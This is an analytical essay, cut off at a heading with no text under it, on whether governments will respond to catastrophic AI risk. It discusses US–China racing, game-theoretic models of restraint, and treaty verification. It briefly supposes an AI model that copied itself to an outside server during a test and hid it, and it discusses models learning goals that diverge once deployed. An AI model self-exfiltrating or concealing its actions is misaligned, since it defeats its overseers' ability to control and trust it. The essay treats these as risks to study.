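# Can governments be assumed unable or unwilling to respond to catastrophic AI risk? The evidence, and what follows for international agreements

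## What the assumption says and the argument built on it

Many proposals for managing the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence assume that governments cannot or will not respond in time. Some versions of this assumption hold that China will never slow its AI developers, others that the United States cannot or will not regulate its own, and others that states in general do not act on such dangers until it is too late. People who accept one of these versions tend to conclude that an international agreement to limit AI is wasted effort, and that a country should either win the race to build the most powerful systems or threaten any rival that seems likely to win it. People who reject the assumption tend to base policy mainly on treaties, inspections and joint pauses.

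The essayist Scott Alexander parodied the debate between the two camps in a short dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026). A Supporter proposes that the US negotiate a pause with China that would bind both countries and that both could verify. An Opponent answers that China would destroy the US if it paused alone. The Supporter repeats that the pause would be mutual, and the Opponent repeats that China would race ahead, until someone cuts the Opponent's microphone. During the exchange, the Supporter lists the objections he would rather discuss. China might refuse, though Chinese scientists have joined low-level talks and a country that is behind has more to gain from a pause. China might sign and cheat, though each side could monitor the other's data centres, perhaps less intrusively than nuclear inspectors work. A pause might cost too much, though it could cover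 only the training of new systems and leave existing ones running.

Alexander complains that almost nobody asks for a one-sided pause, and he quotes the people most likely to ask for one. PauseAI, which he calls the biggest activist group in the field, wants a treaty that China signs too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, writes that his goal is not to have one country stop and fall behind. David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of protests, puts a conditional agreement between the United States and China ahead of any international pause.

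Several readers who commented at Astral Codex Ten called the dialogue a straw man. One commenter replied that discussions with the investor Marc Andreessen and with David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had gone almost word for word like that. Others suggested stronger arguments for the Opponent. One wrote that a mutual pause on training would leave China free to build chip factories, so if it began to cheat some years later, an American lead of ten years might have shrunk to two or to nothing. Another doubted that the offer of a mutual pause was sincere, because people who publish a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sound as though they would rather pause alone than not pause at all. Both objections deserve an answer, since neither confuses a mutual pause with a unilateral one.

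A real exchange six months later partly resembled the parody. *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that in September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, along with Demis Hassabis of Google, backed a coordinated slowdown of the industry. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins". Yet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a worldwide slowdown that would "require cooperation with China", according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Trump had some grounds for his answer, since nobody had secured Beijing's consent, and the same article quotes an analyst at the research firm Omdia who thought China "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that later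 that month seventeen Democratic senators urged Trump to seek common testing rules with President Xi Jinping and to consider a mutual pause.

### The danger, the chips and the states that matter

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control. This could happen through misuse (a terrorist who gets a system to help design a pathogen), through accident, or through systems that pursue goals of their own. Systems could acquire such goals because developers train AI by rewarding the behaviour they want, and they can see what a system does much better than why it does it. A system may therefore learn a goal that produces the right behaviour in training but different behaviour once it is in use. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, stress that a superintelligence, meaning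 AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could harm people without hating them. It might want resources that they need. How likely this is remains uncertain. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that such systems pose a large existential risk or that they pose none.

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, is trained on very large numbers of specialised chips. People in the field use "compute" to mean these chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that powers them. Researchers at several companies have found that capability rises in a fairly regular way as compute grows, a pattern they call scaling laws, and Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. This is convenient for governments because officials can count, license and sometimes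 locate chips, which they cannot do with ideas. But Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run better algorithms will let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, an agreement that relies on chips would work only for a limited time, though possibly a long one.

Companies in the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in frontier AI, according to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei, who ranks China second in capability and considers it the country most likely to overtake the United States. The next most important states are those that make the chips or the tools for making them. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest ones. The United States already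 uses this concentration of suppliers. In November 2026, it signed a declaration on protecting the AI supply chain with nine partners, including Japan and South Korea (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). On the same day, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop companies headquartered in China from accessing advanced American chips through data centres in third countries.

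### The argument in four steps

Restraint here means that a state limits, slows or pauses frontier AI development under its jurisdiction, and racing means that it speeds that development up to get or stay ahead of a rival. The case against negotiating runs as follows.

1. The rival government will not restrain its developers.
2. A state that restrains alone loses its lead or its security.
3. No terms, checks or threats would change the first premise.
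4. So a state should race, or deter, and not negotiate.

Premises 1 and 2 support only refusing to pause unilaterally, a position Alexander's Supporter immediately accepts. To go further, the argument needs premise 3, which the Opponent in the dialogue never states. Someone who believes that China will not restrain its developers as things stand can also believe that it would under a treaty with inspections, and would then have good reason to negotiate.

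Premise 1 is about how governments behave, so the evidence on it is what they have done, including their laws, budgets and orders on AI and their responses to earlier warnings about other disasters. Forecasters may read that record too pessimistically because of what the philosopher Stefan Schubert calls sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avert a disaster they can see coming. Game theory is also relevant, because a rival's choice may depend on what it expects the other side to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt, each does best by matching the other.

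An official in Beijing could make the same argument with the United States as the "rival" in premise 1, and could cite the American president as evidence. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told Asian and Pacific leaders in November 2026 that his country would "oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". (SI, for super intelligence, has been the administration's term for AI in general since September 2026.) Based on that speech, the Chinese version of the argument has at least as much evidence as the American one.

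Premise 2 covers two kinds of loss, a commercial loss and a loss of security. A country can lose a commercial lead and remain safe. The more serious claim is about security, and Lawfare sums it up before rejecting it: the nation that loses the race "will be dominated at best". Rendall and colleagues report the fear that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. They also report doubts about it. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would work even against a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to erode any lead. Assessing premise 2 therefore requires evidence about how large leads are, how quickly a lead turns into military power, and how long a state would have to react if its rival broke out of an agreement. The premise is plausible for a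 long and complete halt, but much weaker for a rule that developers must test a model before releasing it.

The evidence relevant to premise 3 is the history of arms control between states that distrusted each other, the methods inspectors could use to check compute, and any agreements Washington and Beijing have reached so far. As stated, the premise also undermines half of the conclusion. Deterrence works only on a government that gives way to threats, so anyone who recommends it has to narrow premise 3 to the claim that threats can succeed where agreed terms and inspections fail. That position is coherent, but a threat strong enough to stop a rival from racing could also help enforce a treaty, so a defender of deterrence needs to explain why the treaty should be left out.

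The conclusion also requires a premise missing from the numbered list, that a race is better than the alternatives. Rendall and colleagues think it is worse, because the rival might win, the race might set off a war, or humans might lose control of what they build. They quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were to fall behind.

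Advocates of racing have an answer to this. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could use part of that lead to work on safety, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. Because he would postpone negotiation rather than rule it out, his view is easier to defend than step 4 as written. Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan assumes China would not attack before the United States finished, that it would afterwards submit or be defeated without unacceptable losses, and that Washington would care enough about safety to use the lead for it. Lawfare's contributors go further and argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation can help both powers reach advanced AI at about the same time and keep the balance between them.

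### Three versions of the assumption

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei made the case about China as plainly as anyone has. He denied that AI must turn against people, but called systems that are intelligent, persistent and hard to control "a recipe for existential danger". He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, because the economic and military rewards were too great and there was no real means of enforcement. He could not see how anyone would persuade them otherwise. These claims are premises 1 and 3 of the argument. By September he was proposing a slower pace worldwide, with China's cooperation. This does not necessarily contradict the essay, since slowing down is a smaller request than stopping, but the proposal makes little sense if China is certain to refuse.

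Amodei's complaint about the United States is instead that its political institutions are slow. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a day to say hello. The comparison implies no bad will. Congress can take several years to act, he writes, and in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes a different obstacle, a president who puts American dominance first, alongside a Congress too divided to legislate.

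The version about governments in general appears in *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They write that, as of August 2025, governments had "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response". In their view, each group leaves the problem to another: policymakers in Washington often think the companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry say that regulation will fix things. The supplement also reports a contrary forecast from Google's chief executive, who called the underlying risk pretty high but argued that humanity becomes more likely to rally as the danger grows. Yudkowsky and Soares find it outrageous that someone building the technology would rely on this. Whether he is right about how people behave is a separate question, on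 which there is historical evidence.

### Four explanations of the same inaction

These statements all predict that governments will fail to act, and they disagree about the reason. Four explanations cover most cases.

A government is *unable* to act when it lacks the knowledge, legal authority, administrative capacity or political continuity, whatever its leaders want. It is *unwilling* when it could act but prefers not to, even if others would reciprocate. It is *conditionally willing* when it prefers joint restraint to a race but will not go first alone. In this case, as Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. A government is *unconvinced* when it does not believe that the danger is real, or near enough to justify acting, and so has not formed a view on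 joint restraint.

Arden, an invented country, has two frontier companies, and its rival Boral has one. In March a testing institute tells Arden's cabinet that a new model copied itself to an outside server during a trial and hid the fact. A year later Arden has passed no law, delayed no training run and made no offer to Boral. Newspapers in Boral conclude that Arden's leaders want to win whatever the consequences. They may be right, but Arden's inaction would look the same from Boral if it had other causes. The cabinet may have drafted a bill that lapsed when the coalition fell, and its lawyers may then have found that no ministry had the power to stop a training run. Ministers may have wanted both countries to stop but expected Boral to exploit any delay. Or they may have put the report down to a faulty test and forgotten about it.

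| Explanation | What would point to it | What might change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unable | Leaders push for limits, and a legislature, a court or a lack of staff defeats them | Legal powers, experts, a settled majority |
| Unwilling | The cabinet rejects a mutual limit with inspections that its own experts call adequate | Higher costs, threats, new leaders |
| Conditionally willing | The cabinet names terms, makes counter-offers and pays for research on inspection | A credible offer from Boral |
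| Unconvinced | The cabinet skips even cheap precautions that would not slow its companies, such as emergency plans | Test results, an incident, trusted advisers |

The most useful evidence would be Arden's answer to a serious offer from Boral. An unwilling government turns it down, a conditionally willing one bargains over the details, and one that is unable may accept and then fail to deliver. Until Boral makes such an offer, even a long record of inaction can't show which explanation is right, partly because Boral itself has been silent. Speeches are weaker evidence, because a conditionally willing government may feign indifference to get better terms, and an unwilling one may profess goodwill without committing to anything.

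Governments consist of many people, so more than one explanation can hold at once. The seventeen senators wrote as if they were conditionally willing. In the same month, Trump said that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen", which sounds unconvinced, although his talk of winning would also fit an unwilling government. Governments may also fail to keep their commitments over time. One reader at Astral Codex Ten asked whether any American administration could be trusted to keep its word on a pause, even under a treaty, and worried most that an intelligence or military agency would defect in secret. Such a government could sign a treaty sincerely and still be unable to comply.

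Governments that are unconvinced of the danger are common enough to treat as a separate category. Amodei complained in January 2026 that many American policymakers seemed to see nothing to worry about, and that some denied that AI posed any risks. An adviser whom Yudkowsky and Soares know reported in June 2025 that Congress, with important exceptions, did not seem to believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. Thorbecke, in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes similar doubt in China, where Beijing has dismissed some of the warnings as "fearmongering" and suspects an attempt to hold the country back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to feel them. Doubt about the danger can therefore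 lead people to race even when they don't want to. Unlike the other explanations for government inaction, this doubt could be overturned by a single bad incident.

### Five levels of response

People who say that governments will not respond, and people who reply that governments already have, are often talking about different things. A government can take five steps:

1. It recognises the danger.
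2. It builds the means to assess it, such as a testing institute with expert staff and access to the companies' models.
3. It binds its own developers with rules that have legal force.
4. It agrees limits with other states.
5. It enforces those limits, and acts when somebody breaks them.

Governments need not reach the levels in order. Two states could agree on limits first and then pass the laws to comply. But the levels distinguish "some response" from "an adequate response", meaning one that reduces the risk enough and in time.

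A government can acknowledge the dangers of AI without stopping any training run. In the speech in which he ruled out anything that would control or stifle the technology, Trump also said that it had "some bad elements" and that people had to be very careful with it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a policy document of September 2026, goes further in describing the danger. Thorbecke notes its warning of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and its statement that the question of human control demands vigilance.

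Other measures appear to reach a higher level than they do. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with the leaders of six American companies in September 2026, resembles a set of binding rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator for the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States, points out that the companies "believe" they "should" adopt certain controls, wording that no government lawyer would accept in an enforceable agreement. By contrast, the committee's own deals must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The declaration that ten countries signed in November is an international agreement about AI, but it protects supply chains and doesn't limit what anyone may build. Trump and Xi agreed that month that humans must always take part in military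 decisions made with AI, but the understanding appeared in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, whose source was the American treasury secretary.

For comparison, Amodei's proposal of June 2026 would reach the third level. It would require outside experts to test every model above a certain amount of compute for four dangers (cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three), and it would let the government block the release of any model that failed. He also worried that the measures governments were then starting to take were at least a year behind the technology, in which case even the right law could come too late.

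The fifth level, enforcement, is the furthest off because there must first be limits to enforce. Governments may already be developing some of the means for other reasons. The United States adopted its rule on chips in third countries to compete with China, and the rule is too new to have proven effective. But a government that tries to track chips through foreign data centres is learning to do part of what an AI treaty's inspectors would have to do.

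## How a belief about a rival can make itself true

A conditionally willing government will race if it expects its rival to race. The rival may have been holding back on the same condition, but it now has evidence that holding back was a mistake. Neither government wanted a race, but each can justify racing by pointing to the other. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe, and that state responds with steps of its own. Robert Jervis gave the classic account in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Rendall and colleagues warn of an intense security dilemma over AI, because the first state to reach superintelligence might be able to dominate the rest.

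A belief about a rival can make itself true in this way only if it changes what the believer does. It can do so in a stag hunt, where each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does.

### Two games and some invented numbers

In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately and offer each a lighter sentence for informing on the other. Informing shortens a suspect's own sentence whether or not his partner informs, so each suspect informs, even if he is certain the other will stay silent. Both then serve longer sentences than if neither had informed.

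In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. Each stays only if he expects the other to stay. Both staying and both leaving are stable, meaning that neither hunter gains by changing his choice alone. The hunt can therefore fail because of what the hunters expect of each other, even though both would rather have the stag.

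Arden and Boral, the invented rivals, can serve as an illustration. Each chooses between restraint and racing. If no catastrophe happens, a state gets 4 when both restrain, 5 when it races alone, 2 when both race and 0 when it restrains alone. If anyone races, a catastrophe follows with probability *r* and leaves both states with −10. The payoffs are arbitrary and estimate nothing. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives Arden these values:

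| What happens | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Arden races alone | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| Arden restrains alone | 0 | −1 | −2 |

At *r* = 0 this is a prisoner's dilemma. Arden gets 5 instead of 4 by racing if Boral holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if Boral races, so racing is always better. Racing alone is worth 5 − 15*r*, which falls below 4 once *r* rises above 1/15, or about 7%. The game is then a stag hunt, in which restraint is the best reply to restraint but racing is still the best reply to racing. If Boral races, Arden is exposed to the catastrophe either way, and by holding back it would also lose the race.

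Arden's choice then depends on how far it trusts Boral. At *r* = 0.1, Arden loses 1.8 if it trusts Boral wrongly (it gets −1 instead of 0.8) and only 0.5 if it distrusts Boral wrongly (3.5 instead of 4). It should restrain itself only if it thinks the probability that Boral will do the same is at least 1.8/2.3, or about 0.78. At *r* = 0.2, Arden loses 1.6 by trusting wrongly and 2 by distrusting wrongly, so the threshold drops to about 0.44. A government that puts the chance of Boral's restraint at 60% should therefore race if it thinks the danger is 10%, and restrain itself if it thinks the danger is 20%.

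In these numbers, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. People who defend racing often assume the same when they argue that the risk will exist anyway. But suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 30% with two, because each cuts corners to beat the other. Arden then gets −1 if it restrains itself alone and −1.6 if it races too, so it should restrain itself even if it is certain that Boral won't.

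Inspections can also change the game, even for governments with no fear of AI. Take *r* = 0 again, and suppose that each side has a probability *d* of catching a cheat within the response window, before the cheat's lead becomes decisive. If a cheat is caught in time, both sides race. Cheating then brings 5 if it isn't caught in time and 2 if it is, which averages 5 − 3*d*. It stops being advantageous at *d* = 1/3. Above that level, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, although some trust is still necessary. At *d* = 1/2, for example, Arden should comply only if it thinks Boral is at least two-thirds likely to comply.

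### Unequal rivals, and what they know about each other

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents a fuller version of this game. Two states each choose to pause or race. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper varies how far one state is ahead, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build one.

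Four situations can result. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If both think it would be less bad than letting the rival win, both race. Roussel and colleagues call this situation preemption, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case of it. A stag hunt lies between these two situations. The fourth arises only between unequal rivals, when the leader is far enough ahead to be careful and pauses, while the laggard sees a small chance to overtake and races. The leader may then need to offer the laggard something for stopping, since the leader's pause gives the laggard an opening.

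Preemption is most likely when the two states are evenly matched, because a little less caution could then decide who wins. This complicates the argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. Evenly matched states have good reasons to sign a truce but are also the most tempted to break it, so they would need better inspections. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's prize is smaller. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, since neither side can then be sure that a sprint would produce it.

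Earlier modellers treated safety as a matter of degree. In *Racing to the precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied competitors who can give up safety for speed. Roussel and colleagues summarise the result: competition leads developers to skimp on safety, and knowing too much about a rival's progress makes this worse. A developer who knows he is slightly behind can see that slightly less testing might put him in front. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests a similar finding. Since Armstrong's paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager have studied the same trade-off in races between states in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. Opponents of racing cite both papers when they argue that a race reduces safety.

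Inspections can still help despite the finding about information. A stag hunt goes better when each side can see what the other is doing, and a state can learn that its rival is keeping an agreement without learning how good the rival's systems are. An inspector might confirm that nobody has started a forbidden training run and report nothing about the models already in use. The danger that Armstrong and his colleagues identify comes from knowing who is ahead during a race, and it would be smaller between states that had stopped competing for the lead.

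### The argument that the race creates itself

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who works on frontier AI risk, applies this logic to the United States and China in a chapter called *The most dangerous fiction*. The fiction of the title is that the two countries are racing towards a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of his co-authors, quotes his warning that this story could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. An essay collection from Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) contains similar warnings. The argument has the following steps.

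1. Each government would restrain its developers if it trusted the other to do the same.
2. Officials in one country come to believe, on thin evidence, that the other is racing.
3. They speed up their own development and lose interest in negotiating.
4. The other government sees this and begins to race, which confirms the original belief.

If each government would hold back provided it trusted the other to do the same, they are in a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this is the case. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and care most about survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race endangers even the winner. A rival that foresaw its own defeat might attack the project before it was finished. An AI able to overpower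 a superpower's military would be just as dangerous to its owner if the owner lost control of it. And if the AI stayed obedient, the few people who commanded it could use it to overthrow their own government. They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", which is another name for a stag hunt.

Their example gives a state a payoff of 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it cooperates alone. With those payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think that verification "could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They add that their analysis would hold even if states only mildly preferred mutual cooperation. The game would still be a stag hunt, but a state might need to be very confident that its rival would cooperate, as in Arden's case at *r* = 0.1, and imperfect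 inspections might not be enough.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state races. The United States believes that it has a 90% chance of controlling a superintelligence, so building one carries a 10% risk of disaster. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds, because 10% is the smaller risk. But the 20% could change. If American restraint, perhaps with a treaty, brought the chance of a Chinese project down to 5%, the same reasoning would favour holding back. The self-fulfilment argument rests on the possibility that a state's choices affect what its rival does, and anyone who treats the rival's behaviour as fixed has ruled that out by assumption.

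In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar position more cautiously. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.) They start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, which form a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the payoff for a joint race from 2 to 1, because it would add to several separate risks, including nuclear instability, and would leave researchers less time to study each generation of systems before the next replaced it. They also lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate. Spies can steal a trained model, saboteurs can disable a data centre, and dominance may require a lead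 of many steps in capability.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is strictly correct, but under their corrected payoffs a state still never does worse by racing, and it does better if its rival races, so it has a reason to race unless it is certain its rival will hold back. Any further reduction in the value of racing while the rival holds back would turn the game into a stag hunt. They suggest such a reduction when they note that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. They also ask readers to rely on the order of the payoffs, not their size.

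Transformer presents a good deal of evidence that interested parties spread the belief that China is racing to build AGI. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, a website funded by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose a bill on safety testing, saying it would let China take the lead. Claims made out of self-interest could still be true, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that neither public rhetoric nor visible investment showed China pursuing an AGI race.

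The belief has also influenced policy, though not consistently. According to Transformer, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because officials thought whoever reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. But several of Trump's officials and advisers doubt that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction, and David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Officials who want to outsell China in chips and software don't need to believe that it has a superintelligence project, and wouldn't slow down if they learned it had none.

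The effect on the rival is the hardest part to document. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state that races may persuade its opponent that racing is necessary, and that mutual restraint is hopeless even when it isn't. Transformer reports an example from Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The example illustrates the mechanism that the argument requires, but it is a single remark and doesn't show that Beijing changed any policy as a result. A country with too few advanced chips might also be unable to match an American sprint, however alarmed its leaders were.

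### When the rival would race anyway

According to the online essay *counter considerations on ai arms races*, advocates of racing tend to claim that China would race regardless of what the United States did, and seldom say that they would be happy to provoke it. If they are right about China, their belief didn't create the race, and correcting American rhetoric won't prevent it.

Chinese leaders could be in that position because they don't take the danger seriously, and so could American ones. In the illustration, each government acts on the *r* it believes in, so one that puts *r* below 1/15 is playing a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the true value. Rendall and colleagues, citing Ó hÉigeartaigh's own chapter, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. One doubting government is enough to cause a race. If Boral puts *r* at 0.03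 and Arden puts it at 0.2, Boral races, and Arden's best reply is to race as well, even though it fears the result. Assurances of Arden's good faith wouldn't change Boral's choice, so Arden would do better to show Boral its test results.

Roussel and colleagues believe that estimates of the danger are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which collected over 30,000 signatures, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But this evidence mostly reflects the views of researchers and the public, and a few leaders will make the decision.

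A government may also take the danger seriously and still race if the prize is large enough. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a mathematical model of a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster would ruin both sides. In what the paper calls a "suicide region", players deploy early even though they expect a loss on average, because they expect total defeat if the other side moves first and so gain little by waiting.

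Suppose that, in the illustration, the value of racing alone rises from 5 to 8 and the value of restraining alone falls from 0 to −8, because the loser is now at the winner's mercy. The danger then has to exceed 22%, up from 7%, before restraint is the best reply to restraint. Even at *r* = 0.3, Arden should restrain only if it is at least 83% sure that Boral will too, compared with 29% under the original payoffs. Yet Arden prefers joint restraint to a joint race by the same margin in both versions. So Katzke and Futerman are mistaken if they mean that a wide gap between joint restraint and a joint race always makes a little trust sufficient. The trust needed also depends on how much a state suffers when it restrains and its rival doesn't, and the decisive military advantage they assume would make that outcome terrible. Their best answer is that a joint race would be almost as terrible, so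 a state that trusted wrongly would be only slightly worse off than if it had raced.

Winning the AI race may be worth less than either side assumes. Lawfare argues that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly from leaders to followers. States could also reduce the value of winning by agreeing to share the gains. In the model with the suicide region, an agreement to share a large enough part of the winner's gains removes the region. But the winner would have to keep this promise when nobody could force it to, so the laggard would want the sharing to begin before the race was over.

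Private companies may race regardless of what governments believe. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, says that American companies are racing to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no AGI race was under way, partly because governments had invested relatively little in cutting-edge systems, but low government investment is weak evidence about companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Two governments that trusted each other completely would still face a race if neither restrained its own developers. But companies may also be conditionally willing to stop. In a model described in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When firms can't observe each other well, this becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the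 others will quit first. A government could end such a contest at home by ordering all its companies to stop at once, but it would still have to deal with foreign ones.

Finally, an official might accept that the game is a stag hunt and still prefer to err on the side of distrust. At *r* = 0.1, Arden loses more than three times as much by wrongly trusting Boral as by wrongly distrusting it, so racing is the prudent choice for any government less than 78% sure that its rival will restrain itself. This argument is sound if the two sides choose once and simultaneously, but real rivals watch each other. If Boral would have restrained itself but races because it sees Arden racing, Arden gets 0.8 instead of 4. It then loses 3.2 by distrusting Boral, rather than 0.5, and the threshold falls from 78% to 36%. Distrust is therefore hardest to defend as the safe option when a rival reacts to what it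 sees, which is also when the self-fulfilment argument is strongest.

None of this helps much against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do in that case. They say such certainty is unrealistic, and that a state that isn't racing can still use cooperation or deterrence to change its rival's mind.

### Signals that an unwilling government would not send

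If Arden is conditionally willing, it needs a way to show Boral this. A speech isn't enough, because an unwilling government would also want Boral to slow down and could give the same speech. Katzke and Futerman count a public statement as a weak commitment, because a government that breaks its word loses some credibility and little else. They doubt that any realistic promise between states could outweigh a threat to survival.

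A costly signal is an act that a sincere government would find worthwhile and an insincere one would not. Suppose that a sincere Arden puts *r* at 0.2. If Boral believes Arden is sincere, both restrain and Arden gets 4; otherwise both race and Arden gets −0.4. Arden should therefore be willing to give up as much as 4.4 to be believed. An insincere Arden, which puts *r* at zero and means to race in any case, gets 5 if Boral believes it and 2 if Boral doesn't, so it should give up no more than 3. Boral could therefore tell whether Arden is sincere by seeing whether it takes a step that lowers its payoff by 3.5.

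Other acts are informative because they would harm a cheating government much more than an honest one. If Arden lets Boral's inspectors into its largest data centres, they are more likely to catch any cheating. An honest Arden loses little by this, apart from any secrets the inspectors might pick up. Katzke and Futerman suggest that states could limit that loss by keeping the computers that train the most advanced systems away from those that run military AI. A government that moved its military systems out of a training site before anyone asked would be giving up some convenience to prepare for future inspections, which an unwilling government has no reason to do.

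| What Arden does | What it costs a government that means to race | Why Boral might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a speech in favour of a joint pause | Almost nothing | Any government could give it |
| Passes a law that halts large training runs as soon as Boral passes a matching one | Its freedom to race, if Boral accepts | The next legislature could repeal it |
| Admits Boral's inspectors to its largest data centres | A higher chance that they expose it | It might train systems somewhere else |
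| Halts its biggest training run for a month and offers to extend the halt if Boral joins | A month of its lead | The run might have had technical trouble |

The conditional law is close to what Katzke and Futerman recommend, which is a credible promise to cooperate if the other side does. Its advantage is that Arden doesn't have to go first. If Boral never passes its own law, Arden's law has no effect, and Arden has lost almost nothing.

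A halt is more convincing because Arden loses time whatever Boral does, but that is also why people fear unilateral restraint. Arden can limit the risk by taking small steps. If it halts for a month and Boral doesn't respond, it has lost a month and learned something about Boral. If Boral does respond, both can halt for longer. This works only while a month's lead is not decisive. In the model with the suicide region, verification slows the race during development but creates instability near the end, when a sudden breakout could win everything. Governments that want to test each other's intentions without risking much would therefore have to start well before either believes it is about to win.

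## Whether governments act on warnings, and what past agreements between rivals show

Rival governments can start testing each other's intentions early only if they notice the danger early. Many people doubt that they will, and also expect a rival to refuse an agreement or cheat on it. Both beliefs are about how states generally behave, so past dangers and agreements are evidence for or against them, though some of those cases resemble AI much more than others.

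### Predictions and warnings

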